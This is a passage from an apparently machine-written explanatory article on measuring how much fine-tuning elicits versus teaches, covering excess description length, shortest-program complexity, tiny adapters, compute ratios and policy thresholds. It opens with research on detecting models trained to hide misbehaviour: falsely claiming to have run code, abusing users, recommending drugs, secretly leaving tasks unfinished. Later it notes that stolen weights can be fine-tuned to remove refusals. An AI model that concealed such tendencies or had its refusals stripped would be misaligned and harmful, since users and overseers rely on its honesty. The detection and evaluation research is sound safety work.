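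Kane and colleagues also tested models in which nobody had deliberately hidden anything. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run computer code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. For each of the three behaviours, they divided its strength after training only 5% of the adapter's weights by its strength after training the whole adapter. The ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two.

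Developers usually train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so resistance from that training may explain part of this difference. Another comparison avoids this problem. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model, tends to express distress in long conversations. It learned to express distress readily with 5% of the adapter's weights trainable, but needed at least 25% to learn to reply in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

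But Gemma can presumably write Greek and talk about birds already, so its need for more trainable weights shows that it had no tendency to respond that way, not that it lacked the ability. The number of trained weights may therefore be a better test for hidden tendencies than for hidden skills. Some behaviours are also harder to learn with few weights. All five misbehaving models struggled to learn to leave a list of tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so in secret.

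### What else changes the count

EDL depends on the training run as well as on the model and the task. Donoway and colleagues show that it changes with the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. A model that learns in small steps makes poor predictions for longer, and those predictions add to the total. If the quick model above had needed 100 examples to come down evenly from 2.0 to 0.2 bits, its EDL would have been about 90 bits instead of 2.7, even though it would have started with the same skill.

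EDL also depends on batch size. Developers usually train on several examples at a time, and the definition counts the loss on the whole batch before the weights change. If the quick model trained on all ten of its examples in one batch, the loss on each would be 2.0 bits and the EDL would be 18 bits. Batches of ten would raise the slow model's EDL only from about 900 bits to 909. The ratio between the two EDLs would drop from over 300 to about 50 without any change in what either model learned.

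Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence on the training method meaningful, because methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. They advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models or tasks. That makes comparisons within an experiment fair, but there is still no universal number of bits below which a result counts as elicitation.

The measurements are also noisiest for the smallest training sets. The uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so it is about ten times larger for one example than for a hundred. The result can also depend heavily on which example comes first. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range or a confidence interval and averaging over several orders of the data.

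A researcher also has to decide which tokens to score. Scoring only the final answer works well for arithmetic questions with short answers. In LIMO and s1, however, the models seem to have learned mostly from the reasoning before the answer, which this method would leave out. Scoring every token includes the reasoning, but it also counts the model's improvement at predicting the writer's phrasing and layout, which can be misleading. For example, the small Qwen models described at the beginning had a falling loss on new examples, which would normally produce a positive EDL, but their reasoning didn't improve.

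EDL measures prediction, so it can't show whether a model predicts better because it follows a general method or because it has found a shortcut. Donoway and colleagues say that it doesn't measure understanding. Measures based on program length also count in bits, but they count the length of the shortest set of instructions that could make the model succeed.

Finally, the definition covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which every example comes with an answer to encode. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on a single problem, and the size of its one answer would be a poor measure of the information the model received from feedback on about 1.9 million attempts. The two kinds of training also seem to store different amounts of information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, adapters trained on demonstrations stored about three times as much information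 specific to the training set as adapters trained by reinforcement learning to the same accuracy.

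## The shortest program that adapts a model

Another way to count bits is to look for the shortest program that makes a model good at a task. The program can contain training examples, new weights or just a prompt, and its length allows all of these to be compared. EDL works only when there are training answers to encode, because it counts what a model learns from them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed the program-length measure at the same 2026 conference as *Bits That Count*, and used it to restate the superficial alignment hypothesis.

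### Task complexity

In their definition, a task consists of the possible inputs, how often each one comes up, and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are problems in words, and an output scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ is

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\},$$

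which is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$. The program has to be self-contained. If it is to solve 90% of grade-school problems, it needs everything required to understand English, plan a solution and do the sums, so it is presumably very long.

Conditional complexity lets the program use a model's weights, $\theta$, without counting them towards its length:

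$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is program $P$ running with access to the model. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference between the two lengths:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

Suppose the shortest self-contained program that scores 90% is ten billion bits long, and the shortest one that does so with access to the model is ten thousand bits long. Access to the model then shortens the program by nearly ten billion bits. If the model were no help, the two programs would be equally long.

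The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from the 1960s defined as the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead consider the shortest program that reaches a target score on a class of problems. Raising the target can lengthen the shortest program but never shorten it.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model makes many complex tasks of practical interest simple, meaning that a relatively short program using the model can score relatively high on each.

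This also makes premise 1, that a few examples carry little information, more precise. The program contains everything the developer adds to the model, so its length is an upper limit on the information the adaptation supplies.

### Three ways to write the program

No general method can exist for calculating the length of the shortest program, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs as Python scripts, most of which come with a file of data or weights, and counted both script and file toward the length.

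Some of the programs store training examples. The model compresses each batch just before training on it, so later batches take fewer bits as the model gets better at predicting them. When the program runs, it decompresses the first batch, trains the model on it, uses the updated model to decompress the second, and so on. Alice and Bob used the same method, but Bob already had the questions, and this program has to store them too. The researchers tried between 8 and 32,768 examples, as well as the full dataset. They calculated the compressed sizes from the model's loss.

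A program can instead store a finished adapter. Each weight normally counts as 16 bits, so an adapter with a million weights takes 16 million bits. For mathematics, the researchers trained the adapters on 395,000 examples, but these don't count towards the program's length because it doesn't need them once the adapter is trained. They also used a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, in which training determines how many weights to keep and how precisely to store each one.

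The shortest programs mostly store a compressed prompt and put it in front of every question. The prompt contains worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, as in URIAL.

A program's length can depend heavily on how it adapts the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that improved after training on 29 solutions also improved substantially with an adapter that had 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the full model. The adapter has about 10 million parameters, which take up 19 megabytes at 16 bits each. If the 29 solutions were as long as those in s1 and took one bit per token to store, they would take up about 17 kilobytes. A program that stored the solutions would then be about a thousand times shorter than one that stored the adapter.

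Counting 16 bits per weight also overstates how much an adapter has learned. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports that even full fine-tuning stored only about 4 bits per weight in its tests.

### How far short programs go

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). They took each model from the end of its first stage of pretraining, before the later stages that often add more mathematics. This weakens the objection that the models had just been trained on millions of worked solutions.

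With no adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. If this program stores a prompt, as its length suggests, the script that handles the prompt takes 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, for the prompt itself. That could hold the answers to very few test problems and couldn't hold a method for understanding and solving them, so nearly all of the skill must have come from the model.

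Further improvement takes much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of a photograph. That program was 275 times as long as the first, and the result was six percentage points higher. Even longer programs did not help much.

Translation from English to French gave a similar result. On BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 without adaptation and 34.43 with a program of 3,992 bits.

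The third task was IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys simple rules such as writing only in lower case or using no commas. Olmo3-7B needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval, compared with 5 million on GSM8K. Obeying a new rule in each prompt is evidently harder to specify than using a single style of answer, which is surprising if format is supposed to be the easy part of fine-tuning.

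Prompts generally scored best at the shortest program lengths, stored examples at middle lengths, and adapters at long ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that the usual arguments for the hypothesis, which cite adaptation with few examples, few parameters or good prompts, all rely on ways of finding short programs.

SmolLM3 seems to be an exception. Its score on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. The researchers take this to mean that pretraining can make a high score achievable, but only with a very complex program.

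However, 6.2 gigabytes is the size of SmolLM3 itself, at 16 bits for each of its 3 billion weights. A program that long can contain a complete fine-tuned model without using the pretrained one. A shorter program could store the fine-tuning dataset, which the researchers put at about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, and repeat the training exactly to produce the same weights. The true complexity at that score therefore can't be much more than $3 \times 10^7$ bits, about 1,700 times less than the published figure.

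Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this reasoning themselves about earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning data would take up much less space. This objection applies even more strongly to their own figure for SmolLM3.

### Before and after post-training

To find out what pretraining contributes, the researchers repeated the tests on models with random weights. On GSM8K, the best score they could get from a random Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained one, so the fine-tuning data alone was almost useless for this task. On IFEval, the random model scored 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%. The random model may have done better there than on GSM8K because a response can obey a rule such as "no commas" without making any sense.

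Vergara-Browne and colleagues then tested the post-trained versions. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. For the post-trained models, making a program longer than $10^4$ bits hardly affected the score, whereas the pretrained Olmo3-7B had needed millions of bits to reach its best. They say that post-training "collapses" the complexity of reaching a high score, and they see this as what it means for post-training to bring out what a model learned earlier.

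Both models' post-training included data for GSM8K and IFEval, which weakens this interpretation. SmolLM3's, for example, contained synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set and examples that follow IFEval's rules. The researchers acknowledge that this training could explain part of the collapse. To separate out its effect, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they plot those results without discussing them.

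The comparison also includes the effects of mid-training, the later part of pretraining, because the pretrained versions date from before it and the post-trained versions come after it. SmolLM3 was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens in mid-training, about 85 times the number of unique tokens in its post-training data. Mid-training may therefore have caused some of the collapse.

Post-training would shorten the program whether it elicited the skill or taught it. If a developer taught a model arithmetic from nothing, a brief prompt would then be enough to make the model use it. Only the length of the program that uses the pretrained model is evidence of what the model had learned before post-training. For Olmo3-32B, that program is short at 72%, which is much better evidence for the hypothesis than the drop in length after post-training.

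### Does a target score answer the critics?

Raghavendra et al. and Lambert took the hypothesis to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model close to its best possible score, and objected that scores keep rising with more training. Vergara-Browne et al. reply by making the target score part of the claim. If a short program takes a model to 72% and a far longer one takes it to 78%, the task is simple at the lower target and more complex at the higher one. The restated hypothesis therefore allows for the last few points to require a much longer program.

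This reply is fair and close to the original claim that a small set of examples could tune a model "sufficiently". It also makes the disagreement a question of measurement, because a curve of scores against program length shows both the early gains and the slow improvement afterwards.

They differ from Chen and colleagues, who called knowledge superficial only if adjusting the output layer could reproduce it. On GSM8K, adjusting Olmo3-7B's output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate compared with those from the other methods. A short program can therefore bring out a skill that adjusting the output layer can't.

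The restated hypothesis is still vague because it doesn't fix how short a program must be or how high it must score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose these values, so they report the whole curve. The choice can decide whether the hypothesis is accepted. Olmo3-7B's scores with programs of $10^5$ bits were far below its maximum, so someone who required the best score at that length would reject the hypothesis, while someone who allowed $10^8$ bits would accept it.

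The researchers argue that a few megabytes is little compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. That standard is very easy to meet, since even replacing every weight in Olmo3-7B would count as a small change. The model's weights take up about 14 gigabytes, and its pretraining text came to 23.7 terabytes, about 1,700 times as much.

No experiment could refute the hypothesis as it stands. Finding a short program shows that one exists, but failing to find one might only mean that nobody has thought of it yet. The hypothesis also covers only "many complex tasks", which allows any number of exceptions.

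The measure is more useful than the hypothesis it was designed to clarify, because it allows claims specific enough to test. Researchers could choose a program length and a target score in advance and check whether a new model reaches that score within that length, or they could compare the lengths two models need to reach the same score. The comparison between random and pretrained weights is a good example, because random weights could have done just as well but did clearly worse.

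### Counting trained parameters

The number of trained parameters is easier to measure than the length of the shortest program. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closes up to half the performance gap to full fine-tuning, and that closing 95% of it takes thousands to tens of thousands. These counts are upper bounds on how many parameters a model needs. They held across several model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

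At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000, well below the millions of bits that an ordinary adapter takes. A program wouldn't need to list which parameters it changes, because it could repeat the random choice from a stored seed.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer parameters, using reinforcement learning. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million, so they designed a method called TinyLoRA that can go down to one. To a layer's weights $W$ it adds the adjustment

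$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^\top.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest patterns in $W$, and each $P_i$ is a small matrix of fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$. Many layers can share the same $v_i$, so a few numbers can change weights throughout the model.

Training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

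Most of the 15-point gain on GSM8K probably came from a change in how the model answered, because the same model scores 88.2% without fine-tuning in another set-up that Morris and colleagues use for harder problems. The results in that second set-up are better evidence, since some of its tests leave more room for improvement.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
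|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. The figures for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from an earlier study, so small differences in testing may affect these shares.

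Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. The results also depended on the model's size and family. With 16 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter version achieved only 29% of the improvement it got from full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. The researchers note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

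Needing to train only a few parameters isn't simply a sign that a model already knows the mathematics, though. Training 196 parameters in the specialised Qwen2.5-7B-Math gave only 29% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, compared with 87% for the general instruction-tuned version. The specialised model presumably knew at least as much mathematics, but it may have needed a bigger change in how it answered. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that the standard chat format lowered its scores.

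### Why reinforcement learning needs so few

Morris and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning needs more parameters because it trains the model to reproduce everything in a demonstration, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the right answer. In their reinforcement learning, the reward gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt, which is whether the answer was right. Over many attempts, irrelevant differences in wording cancel out.

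The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own text, and Chandra and colleagues found that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning might behave differently if the demonstrations were the model's own outputs.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* supports the general idea with an experiment that hid random two-digit codes in the training data for a small Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a code and so was hardly ever rewarded. Reinforcement learning could still store answers that the model often produced by itself, as it did for simple additions. TinyLoRA therefore probably mostly strengthened solutions that Qwen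 could already produce.

In the same work, an adapter stored slightly more arbitrary data on a model with random weights (3.23 bits per parameter) than on a pretrained model (2.96), once training could also adjust the overall scale of the output. Pretraining therefore does not seem to help by giving the adapter more storage space. Nobody would expect 13 parameters to make the random model solve mathematics problems. They can be enough on a pretrained model only because its weights already provide the rest of what the task requires.

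### Few parameters, bits and computation

Training only a few parameters limits how much an update can store. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters can hold at most 208 bits. But the parameter count doesn't limit how many bits EDL would count during training. Suppose training adjusts a single parameter so slowly that the model's loss over 1,000 answers averages half a bit above its final value. The EDL is then 500 bits, although the finished parameter takes up only 16.

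Training few parameters can also take a lot of computation. For GSM8K, Morris and colleagues had the model go through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time, for a total of 90,000 attempts. They repeated this with three random seeds for each of seven learning rates and used the best rate. The model used all of its 7.6 billion weights to generate each token, even when training changed only 13 parameters.

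### What the lengths leave out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' figures are only upper bounds, and nobody knows how close they are to the lengths of the shortest possible programs. The researchers tried to improve on them by storing a small set of examples together with a few weights that control how strongly each batch changes the model, but this did not produce better programs. They can't say whether the programs were already close to the shortest or the idea was a poor one.

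The researchers also don't count the code in Python's libraries, including the ones that load, run and train language models. In theory, switching to a different programming system changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the task, but that amount could easily be larger than a program of 4,358 bits. The researchers admit that someone could abuse the rule by moving a whole program into a library, though they did not do this. A short program could also have the model write out a calculation and let Python work out the answer, so some of the skill would come from neither the program nor the model. Comparisons between programs on the same system are therefore much safer than claims about how many bits a task really needs.

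A task's complexity without a model is even harder to estimate, and the researchers did not measure it. They therefore can't calculate how much information a model contains about a task, or prove that their tasks are complex. They can set an upper limit on that information, because a self-contained program could always include a compressed copy of the model. Zip compression shortened SmolLM3's weights by 20.7%, so the model can't contain much more than $4 \times 10^{10}$ bits of information about any task. That limit is far too high to be informative about grade-school mathematics.

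This gap matters for one of the uses they propose. They suggest that the information a model contains about a dangerous task could show whether releasing its weights would make the task easier. An evaluator could look for short programs that use the model, but would have to judge separately how hard the task is without the model.

Program length also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run or how much work went into finding it. A stored prompt is ready to use at once, while a program that stores 32,768 examples has to train the model before it can answer anything. A short program can even learn a skill from scratch. A chess program, for example, can start with little more than the rules and learn by playing against itself, though its length alone would suggest that it had little to learn.

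## Fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute

Program length doesn't measure how much computation fine-tuning takes. Relative compute accounts for this by dividing the compute used for fine-tuning by the compute used for pretraining. The argument for elicitation is similar to the one based on the number of examples. It holds that if a model improves greatly after fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of its pretraining compute, so little training can't have built the skill, and it must have come from pretraining.

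Researchers usually estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model goes through, counting repeats. The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. When a developer fine-tunes all of a model's weights, $N$ is the same in both stages and cancels out, so relative compute is just the ratio of the tokens.

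Suppose that a developer pretrains a model with 32 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on 25 million, which is roughly five passes through s1's 1,000 solutions. Pretraining takes about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and fine-tuning about $4.8 \times 10^{18}$. The relative compute is

$$\frac{25 \times 10^{6}}{18 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6},$$

or 1.4 parts in a million. Training an adapter instead would save only about a third of the fine-tuning compute, because each token still has to go through the whole model and the error signal has to come back through it.

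The share is so small partly because pretraining compute covers everything the model learns, from French to chemistry. Suppose pretraining taught the model 10,000 skills, using the same amount of compute for each. Each skill then took 0.01% of the compute, and a fine-tuning run of that size could teach one more at the same rate. At that rate, a run that uses 1.4 parts in a million has too little compute to teach a skill unless pretraining taught more than 700,000 of them. A share that small is therefore far better evidence of elicitation than a share of 1%. But this calculation assumes that a model learns a skill no more efficiently from fine-tuning than from pretraining, which is doubtful, since every fine-tuning example may be about the one task, while pretraining text covers many subjects.

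Fine-tuning with 1% of the pretraining compute would cover 180 billion tokens. At EntiGraph's rate of 455 million tokens for 265 texts, that could teach a model the content of about 100,000 texts. A model can memorise a few arbitrary facts by rote with a minute share of its pretraining compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Relative compute gives the cost of fine-tuning but not what the model gained from it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed the gain in compute as well. Their method has three steps:

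1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute $C$.
2. Improve the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, and measure its new score.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute that training would have needed to reach the new score without the improvement.

The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. If it is 5, the improvement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments, and those results often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

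The table gives their estimates for five fine-tuned models, with the cost of fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute.

| Model | What it was fine-tuned for | Cost | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Answering questions with a web browser | about 0.01% | about 13 |
| Toolformer | Using a calculator, a search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts and mathematics, no gain in translation |
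| InstructGPT | Following instructions | about 0.3% | over 3,900 in human preference, no gain on many language tests |
| Orca | Imitating detailed answers from larger models | about 2.5% | about 10 |
| Minerva | Mathematics and science | about 10% | over 67 on hard problems, about 5 on easier ones |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were rough even then. For example, the WebGPT figure compares the effect of eight times as many demonstrations with that of a model 13 times as large, so it doesn't cover the whole effect of fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates together show the typical size of the gains. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

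Toolformer and WebGPT appear to meet the criterion, with large gains from little fine-tuning compute, but much of their improvement came from outside the model. Toolformer uses a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for some facts, and WebGPT retrieves text from web pages before it answers. It is therefore wrong to infer that a model must have learned in pretraining whatever fine-tuning used too little compute to teach.

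InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 also doesn't measure how much skill was latent in the base model. The gain is based on how often people preferred the model's responses, and its developers had trained it to produce responses that people prefer. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may mean only that more pretraining hardly helps with the task. Still, a little fine-tuning can get a base model to answer questions reliably when more pretraining can't, which fits elicitation well.

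Minerva looks more like a case of teaching a new skill. Its developers fine-tuned PaLM, a Google model, on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, using a cleaning method that kept the mathematical notation other methods often strip out. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model then beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM on hard mathematics. Fine-tuning used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, which was plenty to teach new mathematics, though it may also have brought out existing skill.

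Later estimates are informal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models, estimates in a footnote that better post-training is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3 each year. This estimate covers prompting and other techniques as well as fine-tuning. The footnote also estimates yearly factors of 4.2 for growth in training compute and 2.8 for better algorithms. Multiplied together, the three give about 35 times more equivalent compute each year. Anthropic could not yet measure post-training improvements precisely, so it scheduled a new full assessment after every six months' worth of them.

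### Two rules based on a share

The first version of the same policy did use a fixed share. Anthropic (2023) required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. The requirement applied whether the model could do so immediately or only after post-training costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". Post-training here included prompting, tools and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work on a task) as well as fine-tuning.

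Anthropic was worried about stolen models. Someone who steals the weights can almost certainly fine-tune away a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests for less than 1% of the training cost, so refusals would not stop a thief from misusing the model. The company therefore wanted the classification to reflect the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities". The rule is based on the assumption that a small amount of post-training can reveal a model's latent skills, but it would also count a skill that a thief taught the model within the allowance, which makes sense for a rule about security.

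A fixed percentage is also a poor measure of what a thief can spend, because it rises with the model's training cost even if the thief has no more money. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000. For a model that cost ten times as much, 1% would be $5 million.

Anthropic dropped the 1% figure in October 2024. The second version of the policy instead required testers to consider the resources a realistic attacker would have, including fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to test versions of the model without safety training that could hide its abilities. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods can become outdated as research develops. The version in force from July 2026 doesn't set fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute.

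Training compute wasn't always what limited the company's tests under the old rule, either. In a review of the first year, posted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, which takes no training.

The other rule comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025 on how it interprets the EU's AI Act. The Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how the model was made. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

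This threshold exists to spare most developers the paperwork. It is based on the assumption that compute is a reasonable guide to when a modification is big enough to regulate, and it applies whether the modification brings out old skills or adds new ones. For the model pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, a third is 6 trillion, 240,000 times as many as in the small fine-tuning run, so a company could teach the model a great deal while staying far below the threshold.

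### What the ratio leaves out

Relative compute usually leaves out the work of producing the demonstrations. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from 6 million answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues put its fine-tuning compute at 2.5% of its pretraining compute, excluding the compute used to train or run the larger models. They estimate that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 250 times as much as Orca's pretraining. Not all of that should be attributed to Orca, since GPT-4 has many other uses, but the 2.5% figure can't show whether the larger models taught Orca something.

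The same is true of s1, whose 1,000 training solutions were selected from 59,000 generated by a Google model. Generating a token takes about $2N$ FLOP, and training on one takes about $6N$. If the Google model were no larger than s1 and the 59,000 solutions averaged half the length of the 1,000 selected, generating them would have taken nearly twice as much compute as five passes of training on the final set. Including this compute still brings the total to only about 4 parts in a million of pretraining compute. A more serious omission is the Google model's existing knowledge, which no sensible division of its training compute would measure.

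The share also shrinks as pretraining grows. WebGPT's developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 6,209 demonstrations of people using a browser. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this came to 10 to 25 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in pretraining, so fine-tuning used at most 0.008% as much compute as pretraining. For a model pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, the same demonstrations would have made the share 60 times smaller.

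A model pretrained on 60 times as much text probably has more latent skill, but the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute would fall by the same amount if the extra text were irrelevant to the task. A falling ratio over the years therefore mostly reflects companies pretraining on more text, and it can't show that fine-tuning has become less able to teach new skills.

Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem, because it can use a lot of compute without teaching much. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the single problem about a sail, the model made about 1.9 million attempts. Generating the attempts and training on them takes about $8N$ FLOP per token, so if each attempt was 1,000 tokens long, the run used about 100 times as much compute as fine-tuning a model of the same size on 25 million tokens.

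A run with one training example can therefore use far more compute than a run with a thousand. The sail problem is the better case for elicitation if we count examples, but the thousand solutions are the better case if we measure fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute. The number of examples seems the better guide here, since the model already reached the sail problem's answer in more than half of its attempts.

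Developers can run reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than this. If a developer used half as much compute for it as for pretraining, the criterion would be inconclusive. That much compute could teach a model many new skills, but it could also go into making the model more reliable at things it already did occasionally. A small share is at least some evidence that a skill came from pretraining, but a large share is only weak evidence against that.

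### The same fine-tuning for every model

One way around these problems is to give many models the same fine-tuning and check whether their scores rise with pretraining compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, testing them on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and GSM8K's grade-school math problems.

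Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know why newer models did better than older ones with the same pretraining compute. Some developers had begun to include instructions and question-and-answer text in pretraining, or to choose their pretraining data by its effect on test scores. The researchers call these practices "training on the test task". They distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves, and don't regard it as cheating.

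To even out the differences, they fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples, or 200 million tokens. Each model went through its data three times. They then fitted the scores to

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\, \log C - c_e) + \theta x + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute and $r$ is the score from guessing. The constant $c_e$ marks the amount of compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and $\alpha$ sets how fast they improve after that. For models trained after November 2023, $x$ is 1, and for older ones it is 0, so $\theta$ is the advantage of being newer.

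| Test | Newer models' advantage, before | Newer models' advantage, after | $R^2$ before | $R^2$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.943 | 0.989 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.901 | 0.958 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains. Before fine-tuning, the fit depended partly on knowing whether a model was new or old. Afterwards, that made almost no difference, yet the fit was closer, so pretraining compute alone now predicted the scores very well.

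Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and many had scored at about chance level before it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap between new and old models using only older ones. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the test task, and the tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher than the untuned copies on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

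On MMLU, at least, much of the difference between newer and older models seems to have been in handling the multiple-choice format. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored this way. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the possible answers and prompted the models to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models did much better. The questions were the same, so the older models probably had about as much knowledge but were worse at using it in a multiple-choice test.

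This is good evidence that fine-tuning elicited knowledge the older models already had. It also suggests that pretraining compute is better used to predict how high models will score after the same fine-tuning than in the original criterion. Pretraining compute predicts those scores fairly well, whereas the models' scores before fine-tuning can be misleading.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Three passes through 200 million tokens come to 600 million, 24 times as many as in the small fine-tuning run, and the model could easily have learned something new from them. The close fit between scores and pretraining compute doesn't rule that out, because a model with more pretraining may also learn more from the same examples. To tell whether fine-tuning taught a skill or brought out an existing one, researchers would need models with equal pretraining compute, only some of which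 had seen any mathematics before fine-tuning.

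## Whether learning quickly shows that a skill was already there

A small training set, a low bit count and low compute use all suggest that training supplied little of what a task requires. The model must already have had the rest, by premise 3, but the rest may not have been the skill itself.

Suppose a woman learns a card game from three hands and then plays it well. She already knew the suits, was used to taking turns, and understood how scoring usually works, so the three hands supplied very little of what she needed. But she had never heard of the game, so it would be wrong to say that she already knew how to play it.

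### Three explanations of fast learning

She could have learned this quickly for any of three reasons:

- Selection: she already had the complete skill and only had to find out that the game called for it. She might have played the same game as a child under another name.
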